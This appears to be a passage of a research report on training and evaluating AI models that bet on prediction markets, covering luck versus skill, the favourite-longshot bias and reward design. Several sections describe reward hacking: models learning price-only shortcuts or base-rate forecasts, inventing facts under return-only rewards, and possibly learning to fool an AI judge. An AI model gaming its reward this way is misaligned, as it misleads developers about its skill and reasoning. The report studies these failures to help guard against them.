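The correction works only if the developer knows how many strategies they tried, which is hard to know with a trained model. Prompts are the easiest to count. If ten worthless prompts made unrelated bets, the best would look about 1.5 standard errors better than it really was. Prompts for the same model usually lead to similar bets, so the real effect is smaller but can still matter. In Gu and colleagues' test, three prompts for GPT-5.5 gave returns from −0.2% to 16.8%.

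Developers also choose among checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. If they pick the most profitable of 50, luck can add as much as 2.2 standard errors to its measured profit, though it adds less when checkpoints behave alike, as neighbouring ones do.

Reinforcement learning is itself a search, because it strengthens answers that made money in training, even by luck. However, it provides no number of trials to put into the formula. The developer should therefore not use training profits as evidence of skill.

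A cleaner test is to fix the checkpoint, prompt and betting rule, then record the model's bets on later events. This counts as a single trial, however many versions the developer tried beforehand. But if the developer changes the prompt after a disappointing result and reuses the same events, those events become part of the search for a better version.

### Imitating skill with rare large losses

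Even an honest record of one strategy can mislead if the strategy's large losses haven't happened yet. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) that this makes it very hard to design pay that rewards skilled fund managers and screens out unskilled ones.

Suppose a skilled manager beats the market by about 10% a year. An unskilled manager could imitate this by putting the whole fund into one fairly priced 91-cent contract each year. The fund would grow by almost 10% with probability 91% and otherwise lose everything. After five years, 62% of such imitators would still have a perfect record. In general, fair bets can multiply a fund by m with probability 1/m, so smaller gains are easier to fake.

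The argument assumes that investors see the manager's returns but not the positions behind them. It also requires a market where the manager can take on the risk of rare large losses at a fair price, such as the derivatives market that Foster and Young (2008) point to in *The Hedge Fund Game*. Imitating a skilled manager pays best when the imitator shares in gains but not losses. They found, however, that the problem remains substantial even with delayed bonuses, clawbacks or outright penalties, and proved that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled from unskilled managers.

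Prediction markets offer thousands of contracts with this pattern of gains and losses. A model that profits from them by luck during training can learn to keep buying them, without any intent to deceive.

An evaluator who sees every position can detect much of this. They can calculate how many losses the prices imply and how much the account would lose if each unlikely event happened, and check whether the stakes are too large. At a fair price, a 91-cent contract has an expected profit of zero, however often such bets have won so far. Unlike an investor assessing a fund manager, a developer can also run the model on thousands of resolved contracts it hasn't seen, and score forecasts on which it placed no bet.

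But the positions don't show whether the market has priced a rare event correctly. If longshots cost 1 cent and their true chance is 0.5%, it takes about 3,600 independent bets against them for the average profit to reach three standard errors above zero.

### Persistent winners on Polymarket

In a working paper from April 2026, Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck in 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method. They kept the price, size and timing of each trade but, for each event, randomly chose whether to reverse all the account's buys and sells. They repeated this 10,000 times and classed an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the simulated profits.

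This identified 54,477 skilled accounts, or 3.14%. Another 29% made money but not enough to rule out luck, and these lucky winners took about 69% of all gains. Total profit was a poor guide to skill. The Jerusalem Post reported that only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random benchmark, and about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events.

The 3.14% figure is weak evidence of skill by itself, because a test at the 5% significance level can class up to 5% of unskilled accounts as skilled. Repeated success is stronger evidence. Of the accounts classed as skilled on one random set of events, 44% were classed as skilled again on another, compared with roughly 10% of mutual funds in a similar test.

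However, the method as described can classify accounts as skilled just because they buy favourites. Reversing a 5-cent gain produces a 5-cent loss, and the test treats the two as equally likely. But a buyer of fairly priced 95-cent contracts gains 5 cents 95% of the time and otherwise loses 95 cents. An unskilled account has a 36% chance of winning 20 such bets on separate events, which would beat almost every simulation and pass the test. Of the accounts that pass, 36% would pass again on 20 new events. How much this contributed to the 44% is unclear. The orders from accounts classified as skilled also predicted the next price changes, which is better evidence that at least some of these traders had useful information.

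A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the model's bets fixed and simulating the outcomes, using each price as the probability. Twenty straight wins at 95 cents then occur in 36% of simulations. To test for an information edge, the developer can replace each price with the rate at which contracts of that class pay out. A rule that bets on price alone then no longer looks skilled.

Nechepurenko points out that the group Gómez-Cram and colleagues classed as skilled could include arbitrageurs, sports bettors who follow injury news, and people with secret information. The test can also miss real knowledge. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information to make about $410,000 on Polymarket bets about Venezuela. Three suspicious accounts had bet on the same events, and the profit of one matched the indictment. The test classed all three as lucky because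 a single event can't establish repeated skill.

In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. This concentration could arise without skill if a few accounts bet far more than the rest. The researchers also found that success persisted modestly from month to month, but they warn that this may reflect sample selection.

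*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* notes that traders who lose early may quit, while early winners have more money to continue. Long records therefore come disproportionately from people who started well. A developer creates the same bias by shutting down models that lose money early and reporting only those that remain.

*Whether Is Not When* tested whether results persisted by dividing each account's ladders into an earlier and a later half. It also split profits into those from predicting whether an event would happen and those from predicting when. Among 13,241 accounts with timing profits in at least five ladders, 7.8% had a timing profit that was significant at the 5% level. After allowing for luck, the study estimates that 1.4% to 3.8% had timing skill and that almost none had skill at predicting whether events would happen.

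Among accounts that had traded in at least ten ladders, the estimated share with timing skill rises to between 7.0% and 10.7%. Of the accounts that were significant on the earlier half of their ladders, 22.5% were significant on the later half, compared with 9.0% of the others. Some of those that failed the second time may have had skill but too few events to show it.

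## What happens to an exploit when the market changes

A long betting record can show that a rule made money at past prices, but prices may change once other traders find the same error. The best evidence comes from the stock market, where researchers have published hundreds of rules for predicting returns. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 predictors from 80 studies. For most predictors, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst. These portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month in the periods the original researchers had studied. Returns were 26% lower than that average between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

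Luck in the original data can explain at most the 26% decline, because a lucky pattern should fade as soon as it is tested on new data. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the research and traded on it. They also found some evidence that returns fell further for predictors that use only prices and trading data, the ones most like a price-only rule. *Zeroing in on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* puts the decline at 72% for returns since 2005, and at 93% after trading costs.

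But publication doesn't always have this effect. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline only in the United States. They suggest that barriers to trading protect the errors elsewhere. Even in the US, it can be hard to tell whether an error has gone. Martineau (2022) reported that share prices had stopped drifting after earnings announcements by 2006, except among the smallest companies. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, researchers claim in two papers accepted for publication in 2025 that the drift still exists.

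### Fourteen seasons of football

The August 2020 working paper by Winkelmann and colleagues lists season-by-season returns from betting on European football at bookmakers' odds. It covers six simple strategies in each of five leagues from 2005–06 to 2018–19. The strategies include backing every home team, backing the team with the larger crowds, and betting on or against newly promoted teams. Of the 30 combinations of strategy and league, six made money over the whole period.

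The most profitable strategy was backing promoted teams in away matches in Germany. It returned 6.3% overall, but single-season returns ranged from −51% to +50%. The same strategy lost 16.7% in France, 20.4% in Italy and 21.7% in England. In England, backing home teams against promoted visitors returned 4.4% and made money in ten of the fourteen seasons, but the same bet lost money in the other four leagues.

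Suppose a bettor had picked the strategies that made money in the first seven seasons. Eight of the 30 did, with an average return of 4.8% if every season counts equally. Over the next seven seasons, only three of those eight made money, and the eight averaged a return of −1.8%. The 22 rejected strategies lost 7.5%. Choosing by early results would therefore have helped the bettor lose less but not make a profit, even though bookmakers' margins fell from over 10% to about 5% during the study.

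This fits with what Winkelmann and colleagues later concluded, that the biases are neither persistent nor systematic across leagues. Even the favourite-longshot bias has changed direction in English football. Earlier studies found that backing heavy favourites was profitable in the early 1990s, and that backing heavy underdogs was profitable between 2002 and 2006.

In American football, researchers disagree about why home underdogs have been good bets. Dare and Dennis argued in 2011 that bettors underestimate how many points these teams will score. Humphreys, Paul and Weinbach, in *Bettor Biases and the 'Home-Underdog' Bias in the NFL*, found contradictory results in more recent data and pointed instead to bettors' fondness for the best teams. The explanation affects how long a rule of betting on home underdogs might keep working, because bettors could learn to predict scores better but may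 go on backing the best teams whatever the price.

### Whether Kalshi's bias is shrinking

Bürgi and colleagues found some evidence that the bias on Kalshi is weakening. They repeated their straight-line fit of profit against price for each year. The slope is the extra profit, in cents, for each extra cent of price, so a steeper slope means a stronger favourite-longshot bias. The last two columns of the table below show the profit each line implies.

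| Year | Slope | Profit on Yes at 5 cents | Profit on Yes at 95 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.041 | −1.4 cents | +2.2 cents |
| 2022 | 0.023 | −1.5 cents | +0.6 cents |
| 2023 | 0.036 | −1.4 cents | +1.9 cents |
| 2024 | 0.048 | −1.6 cents | +2.8 cents |
| 2025, to April | 0.021 | −1.7 cents | +0.1 cents |

The slope fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025, but it had been almost as low in 2022 before rising again. The 2025 figure covers only four months, just after Kalshi started offering sports contracts.

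The cheap contracts show no improvement. On these lines, a trader who bought No against 5-cent Yes contracts would have earned slightly more in 2025 than in any earlier year. The change was in the expensive contracts, where a trader who bought Yes at 95 cents would have lost nearly all of the 2024 advantage. These figures are approximate because a straight line is a crude summary of prices from 1 to 99 cents. Still, a single measure of the bias can shrink while a particular trading rule stays profitable.

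### Why the favourite-longshot bias has lasted

The favourite-longshot bias still appears in many markets more than 75 years after Griffith described it, so an exploit can be narrow and still last a long time.

Publicizing a pricing error removes it only if someone can profit by trading against it. At a racetrack or a bookmaker, the operator's cut usually makes such trades unprofitable. *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) describes a model of a monopoly bookmaker in which longshots return less than favourites but no easy strategy makes money.

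On an exchange, where makers have profited from the longshot bias, something else must sustain it, which may be a steady supply of longshot buyers. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that 30% of the Polymarket accounts that most strongly favoured longshots were still in the top tenth six months later, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Even the most experienced fifth of accounts lost 22% on longshots, compared with 38% for the least experienced fifth.

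Betting against longshots can also show a loss on paper before it makes a profit. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tracked one set of longshot purchases through to the outcome. A day after purchase, the contracts were trading 6.6% above what the buyers had paid, but by the end the buyers had lost 36%. Even if the buyers could not have sold at those higher prices, a fund on the other side of the trade that has to report its results daily could still find it unattractive.

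### Fees, large orders and closed accounts

A trading rule can become unprofitable even if the pricing error stays the same. A taker on Kalshi who buys No against 5-cent contracts keeps about a quarter of a cent after costs, so doubling the fee would turn the profit into a small loss.

The trader's own orders have a similar effect. In the inflation market described earlier, Bürgi and colleagues show $33.60 worth of Yes contracts on offer at 32 cents and another $3,336 worth at 33 cents. Suppose a trader correctly values the contract at 32.5 cents and spends $1,000. Ignoring fees, the first 105 contracts have a total expected profit of 53 cents, and the rest have an expected loss of about $14.60. A simulator that filled the whole order at 32 cents would record an expected profit of $15.60, and a model trained in it would learn to place orders that are far too large.

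The total profit available is also limited. Traders staked a median of $8,982 on each Kalshi contract in the study, counting both sides. If such a contract always traded at 5 cents, someone who took the No side of every trade would earn only about $144 from the average pricing error of 1.6 cents, before costs. Many copies of one trained model would have to share that $144, and their No purchases would push the price towards the point where the rule stops working.

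Bookmakers can refuse the bets. They take the other side themselves, so a customer's winnings are their losses, and they often restrict accounts that win. In 2017, Lisandro Kaunitz, Shenjun Zhong and Javier Kreiner described a strategy of betting on odds that were unusually generous compared with the average across bookmakers. The strategy used only prices and made money over five months of real betting, but bookmakers then limited their accounts. An exchange has less reason to restrict winning accounts because it collects fees from both winners and losers.

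### Taking the rule to another market

Some markets have the opposite bias. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) notes that researchers have found overpriced favourites in US baseball and ice hockey betting. *Betting on a buzz* (Ramirez, Reade and Singleton, 2022) describes a review suggesting that longshots tend to be overpriced where there are many possible winners, as in horse racing or golf, and favourites where there are few, as in team sports. Tennis is an exception, because several studies have found overpriced longshots even though a match has only two possible winners.

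Suppose a model learned to buy No on every contract priced under 10 cents. It learned this in the market from the start of the report, where 30 of 1,000 contracts at 5 cents paid out. Its developer then moves it to a market where the price is still 5 cents but 80 of 1,000 pay out. If the model buys No on all 1,000, it gains 5 cents on 920 contracts and loses 95 cents on the other 80, for a total loss of $30.

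The informed forecaster is more likely to stay profitable. In the original market, it bought Yes on 21 of the 30 contracts that paid out and 79 of the 970 that did not. If its research separates events equally well in the new market, it will buy Yes on 56 of the 80 contracts that pay out and about 75 of the 920 that do not. It will then make about $49 on those contracts and about $19 by buying No on the rest.

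| Bettor | 30 of 1,000 pay out | 80 of 1,000 pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Price-only rule | +$20 | −$30 |
| Informed forecaster, research still works | +$52 | +$69 |
| Informed forecaster, research finds nothing | | −$30 |

The forecaster still profits even though its probabilities are now wrong. It gives a 21% chance to contracts that pay out 43% of the time, and a 1% chance to contracts that pay out nearly 3% of the time. But each forecast is still on the same side of the 5-cent price as the actual payout rate, so the forecaster places the right bets.

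The last row shows how that protection can fail. A forecaster that learned about elections may find no useful evidence in a new market about the weather, and give every contract its usual 1%. It then makes the same bets as the price-only rule and loses the same $30. A forecaster that repeated the market price whenever it found no useful evidence would place no bets, so it would lose nothing.

The developer might not notice the problem quickly, because the rule still wins 92% of its bets. After 100 independent bets, it has a 9% chance of showing a profit. Larger stakes increase the losses during that delay. Kelly staking on a 3% forecast puts 40% of the bankroll on each No, which would shrink a typical bankroll by about 89% over those 100 bets.

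### Testing on whole periods, subjects and exchanges

Developers often test a model on questions chosen at random from the same collection as the training questions. This can detect memorised outcomes, but it can't show whether a pricing rule will work in a different market. If longshots are overpriced throughout the collection, they will also be overpriced in the test set, so a rule that relies on that mispricing will still do well.

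A better test leaves a whole group of questions out of training. To test for decay, the developer can train on contracts that resolved before a certain date and test on contracts that opened after it. Repeating this with several dates reduces the risk of relying on an unusually good or bad period. In the football example, a single split at the halfway point would have exposed five of the eight strategies that had looked profitable.

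To test whether the model depends on one subject, the developer can train it without political contracts, test it on politics, and do the same for each other subject. Le's study of Kalshi and Polymarket includes a less demanding version of this test. A statistical model of how prices differ from outcomes explained 87.3% of the variation across combinations of subject, time and trade size. When Le predicted each combination using only the others, that figure fell to 71.5%. Leaving out an entire subject would be a harder test, because Le's model could no longer learn from the same subject at other times.

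Testing on another exchange needs more care because Kalshi and Polymarket often list the same event. A model trained on one exchange's election contracts may already have learned who won. The developer should remove shared events from the test set and use the second exchange's fees, spreads and order sizes.

Each held-out group should include enough separate events to give a clear result. With 500 independent contracts at 5 cents, the average profit has a standard error of about 1 cent. That is precise enough to distinguish a gain of 2 cents from a loss of 3, but not to detect a decline of half a cent. The developer should report every group separately, because a large profit in politics can offset a loss in sports in the combined total. Running a price-only rule on the same groups helps explain the results. If the model's profit rises and falls with the rule's, the model has probably learned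 a similar rule.

A developer who has no market with underpriced longshots can imitate one by leaving out some contracts, as in the training experiment proposed earlier. If 30 of 1,000 held-out contracts priced at 5 cents paid out, the developer can keep those 30 and a random 345 of the others to get a test set in which 8% pay out. A model that still buys No on nearly all of them will lose about 3 cents per contract, and the developer can learn this without risking money.

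## Rewards that pay for knowledge of events

A developer whose model fails these tests can retrain it with a different reward. Every reward has shortcuts, so the developer needs to know what each one encourages and which narrow rule would still score well under it.

### Scoring the forecast instead of the bet

The obvious replacement for profit is a strictly proper score. Many such scores exist, and they penalize mistakes differently. To test whether the choice matters, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on 7,076 questions about news events, once for each of five scoring rules. The prompts contained news summaries but no market prices.

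The table gives results on 965 other questions. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that didn't. The last three columns show the estimated improvement in the Brier score from changes in bias, information and noise, each as a percentage of the untrained model's score. Bias is how far forecasts are too high or too low on average, information is how closely they track outcomes, and noise is their random scatter.

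| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |
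| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | | | |

Reducing bias accounted for more than half of the estimated improvement under every rule. Only 27% of the training events happened, and the trained models gave low forecasts more often than the untrained one. A model can get part of this gain just by learning that events in news questions usually don't happen, much as a bettor learns to avoid longshots. Xu and colleagues warn that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage such base-rate forecasts. The models here relied on more than a base rate, though. Answering 27% every time would score about 0.204, and AUC, which doesn't depend on the general level of the forecasts, rose slightly under all five rules.

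The log and Brier rewards produced about equally accurate models. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for each, the average AUC was identical. Brier training added more information but also more noise, and the two effects cancelled out. Taking the median of several answers removes some of that noise. In the main runs, the median of five answers raised the Brier-trained model's AUC to 0.771 and the log-trained model's to 0.752. These results come from one base model and one dataset, so they are weak evidence for always preferring either rule.

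A proper score is much less useful for teaching a model to research events if the model can see the market price. Afifi and colleagues found that models with access to the price scored between 0.186 and 0.215, compared with 0.189 for the market, and none reliably beat it. Without knowing anything about the events, a model can score well by copying the price, and slightly better by changing 5% to 3% on every cheap contract.

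Afifi and colleagues therefore hid the price during training. Without it, their model scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 but slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The questions were hard because they kept only those with prices between 10 and 90 cents. Still, hiding the price removes one shortcut but doesn't guarantee that the model learns much about events. Ye and colleagues had more success with a similar reward. Training cut their AlphaBet model's log-score deficit against the market by nearly half, from 0.726 to 0.399.

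### Subtracting what a price-only rule would earn

A developer who wants to keep rewarding profit could count only the profit beyond what a price-only rule makes. On the 5-cent contracts from the start of the report, 3% of which pay out, the rule is to buy No, which earns 2 cents per contract on average. If the developer subtracts the rule's profit from the model's on each contract, a model that copies the rule always gets a reward of zero.

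Subtracting the rule's profit doesn't change what the model learns. That profit is the same whichever answer the model gives on a contract, so subtracting it shifts the reward for every answer by the same amount. GRPO cancels this shared amount, just as it cancels the price's score under the log-wealth reward. Buying No still earns 4 cents more on average than buying Yes.

A better method is to correct the price before calculating the profit. If 3% of these contracts pay out, the developer can treat Yes as costing 3 cents and No as costing 97. The table shows the average reward, in cents, for buying No and Yes under each method.

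| True chance of the event | Raw profit: No / Yes | Minus the rule's profit: No / Yes | At the corrected price: No / Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4 / −4 | 0 / −8 | +2 / −2 |
| 3% | +2 / −2 | 0 / −4 | 0 / 0 |
| 4% | +1 / −1 | 0 / −2 | −1 / +1 |
| 21% | −16 / +16 | 0 / +32 | −18 / +18 |

At the corrected price, a model that always buys No or always buys Yes earns nothing on average. The informed forecaster earns 3.6 cents per contract, which is the part of its profit that came from information.

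The subtraction can still help if the model can skip a contract for a reward of zero. Copying the rule is then no better than skipping. But buying No always gets zero, so the model gets no credit for recognising that a particular longshot has a 1% chance instead of the usual 3%, as it would with the corrected price.

Correcting the price also has a drawback, as the 4% row shows. The event is more likely than others in its class, so the corrected reward favours Yes, even though buying Yes at the real price of 5 cents loses money on average. A model trained this way therefore shouldn't choose its own bets, although it does learn about events.

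The correction must also be accurate. If the developer sets the price at 2 cents when 3% of contracts pay out, buying Yes on every contract earns an average of one cent per contract, and the model can exploit the developer's mistake instead of the market's. Estimating a 3% payout rate with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 1,200 independent contracts, and the rate may change. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* examined 23 million trades on the winners of sports matches on Kalshi. Prices matched outcomes midway through a contract's life but departed sharply from them as expiry approached. A single correction for all sports contracts would therefore leave some errors in place and create others.

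Under a log-wealth reward with full Kelly stakes, correcting the price makes no difference to training, because the price's score cancels anyway.

### Hiding the price or drawing it at random

The developer could instead ask for the forecast before revealing the market price and placing the bet. This stops the model from copying the price, but it can penalise an honest forecast.

Suppose two equally common kinds of event look identical to the model. One kind has a 10% chance of happening and the other 30%, so an honest forecast is 20% for both. Traders can tell them apart, and Yes costs 12 cents for the first kind and 28 cents for the second. The honest model buys Yes at 12 cents and No when Yes costs 28, and it loses an average of 2 cents on each kind. A model that forecasts 0% buys No on both, gains an average of 2 cents on the first kind and loses 2 on the second, so it breaks even. The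 one-share reward is therefore higher for the absurd forecast of 0% than for the honest forecast of 20%.

The honest model suffers from the winner's curse described earlier because the price contains information that its forecast lacks. Betting smaller amounts doesn't fix this. In Xie and colleagues' horse-racing benchmark, bets based on GLM-5.3-Flash's forecasts lost 55% with equal stakes and 56% with Kelly stakes, so the choice of bets caused the loss.

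A random price avoids this because it carries no information about the event. The model commits to a forecast, and a computer then draws a price and buys one share on whichever side the forecast favours. As shown earlier, prices drawn evenly from 0 to 1 dollar turn the average profit into the Brier score. With other distributions, the average profit for a given outcome is:

average profit = profit with perfect foresight − 2 × ∫ |y − q| w(q) dq

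Here w(q) is the probability density of the random price, and the integral covers the prices between the forecast p and the outcome y, at which the model buys the wrong side.

The two beta scores in the comparison by Turtel and colleagues are the negative of this integral, so their experiment also tested random-price profit, averaged over all possible draws. Beta(2,8) corresponds to prices that average 20 cents, and Beta(8,8) to prices clustered around 50 cents, with 90% of them between 30 and 70 cents.

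As expected, Beta(8,8) gave the worst calibration of the five rewards. Fewer than one in a thousand of its prices fall between 5 and 15 cents, so the model gets almost the same reward whether it forecasts 5% or 15%. Each beta score had only one training run, so luck may explain some of the gap. But the result fits the problem with using real prices, where the reward depends on accuracy only in the range where the price might fall.

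The developer can calculate the average reward over all prices directly, so drawing a random price for each question would only add noise. Averaged this way, a random-price reward is a proper score, and the remaining shortcut is to forecast the base rate.

### Less noisy targets

Even a model trained with a proper score learns from single outcomes, which are noisy. One way to reduce the noise is to reward the model for matching the market price. Levy did this with the 512 most heavily traded open questions on Polymarket. After training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the prices more closely than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model, when both were given the same kind of short background summary.

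Xu and colleagues describe the choice between training on outcomes and training on prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. If 5-cent contracts pay out 3% of the time, a model trained on the price learns to predict 5%. Levy's test also measured success against market prices, so it couldn't show whether the model had information that prices lacked. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly objects that a model trained only on market forecasts will struggle to surpass them, and proposes combining prices with outcomes. The combination keeps part of the bias. With squared error and equal weights, the best forecast for the 5-cent contracts is 4%, still above the 3% payout rate.

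Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, built a less noisy target from past outcomes instead of prices. Their 7-billion-parameter model forecast the winners of American football games in progress. When they rewarded it with the result of each game, training failed, partly because the results were noisy and partly because training made the model's written reasoning incoherent. They then scored each forecast against how often teams in a similar state of play had won in the past. To avoid incoherent reasoning, they either had the model answer without reasoning or prevented the training updates from changing how it reasoned.

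The version that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than an untrained frontier model. However, it had the same Brier score as the frontier model and a simple table of past win rates. The market was slightly more accurate, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information the others didn't have.

The tie with the table is to be expected under this reward. Suppose teams in a certain position win 70% of the time, but the model correctly lowers its forecast for one team to 55% because the quarterback has just been injured. If the past win rate doesn't take injuries into account, the reward penalises the better forecast. It therefore removes noise by rewarding knowledge of the class of events and penalising knowledge of the particular event. It also needs many similar past cases. Football has them, but there is no comparable record for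 predicting whether a given prime minister will resign by June.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the return

Rewards based only on outcomes also reward lucky guesses. A developer can try to prevent this by grading the model's reasons too. Sun and colleagues tested two rewards that do this in the Trade-R1 experiment, where training on returns alone led a stock-picking model to invent facts. For each stock the model chose, a search step found the relevant passages in the source material. Another AI model then scored whether the passages supported the reasoning, whether the reasoning supported the choice, and whether the passages supported the choice. The average of the three scores, s, runs from 0 to 1.

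The first reward adds the reasoning score to the return r:

reward = r + 2s

The second uses the reasoning score to scale the return:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, or r × (2 − s) if not

Good reasoning increases the reward for a gain and reduces the penalty for a loss. Multiplying the gain or loss (r) by the reasoning score (s) fails because a model can shrink the penalty for a loss by reasoning badly. When the researchers tried this multiplication, the reasoning score averaged 0.71 on profitable choices and 0.58 on losing ones.

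| Training reward | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Return only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Return plus reasoning | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| Return scaled by reasoning | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% | 0.78 |

In China, where the training data came from, both rewards nearly eliminated the made-up claims without reducing returns. On US stocks, the reasoning was about as good as the untrained model's, and returns were no better. The check stopped the model from learning to invent reasons, but there is little sign that it taught the model to analyse companies in general.

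The reasoning score was both part of the reward and a measure of success, so the model may have learned to write reasoning that the judge scores highly. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a fixed step and acknowledge that with longer training the model might learn to fool the judge.

The scaled reward also encourages risk-taking. When the reasoning is perfect, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and leaves losses unchanged. On a fairly priced 5-cent contract, a perfectly reasoned bet on either side earns an average reward of 2.4 cents but makes no profit on average, so a model that could decline to bet would learn to bet anyway.

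More importantly for prediction markets, a model that follows a price-only rule can pass the check honestly. It could write that it found no sign the event will happen, that low-priced contracts are usually overpriced, and that it is therefore buying No. This would pass because the evidence supports the reasoning, which supports the bet. A developer may well prefer this to an invented analysis, but the bet still isn't based on knowledge of the event.

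### When profit is the right reward

The best argument for rewarding profit is that it gives little credit for information already in the market price. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, gave 12 models dated news articles and tools to search them. All 12 improved their Brier scores, which here add up the errors on every possible answer, but even the best model scored 0.546, worse than the market's 0.498. Much of what the models found was probably already in the price, so it would improve their Brier scores but be of little use to a trader.

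The score gap also measures a forecaster against the market, but training on it has the same effect as training on the score itself. Training on one-share profit changes which errors matter. If the true chance is 38%, improving a forecast from 50% to 40% raises the expected Brier reward by the same amount whatever the market price, but it raises expected profit only if the price lies between the two forecasts, because the model then switches its bet from Yes to No. A trading firm with a limited training budget would waste effort by improving forecasts without changing any bets.

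Profit also depends on skills that no forecasting score measures, such as waiting for a better price, splitting a large order, or selling before the outcome is known. A firm also has no reason to turn down profit from the favourite-longshot bias just because earning it took no research. Sun and colleagues describe training on returns alone as the standard approach in quantitative finance.

Profit is the right reward when the developer wants the forecasts only for making money in a particular market. The simulator should include realistic trading costs, and the developer should be ready to stop trading when the pricing error disappears. The developer needs a different reward if anyone will read the forecasts as probabilities, rely on the explanations, or ask about events that have no market.

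A firm that wants both could train two models. The first would forecast without seeing the price and learn from a proper score. The second would see the forecast and the price, decide whether and how much to trade, and learn from log wealth after costs. Raven-Agent already separates forecasting from betting, though its betting rules are fixed. The second model might still learn to bet against every longshot, but this wouldn't affect the forecasts.
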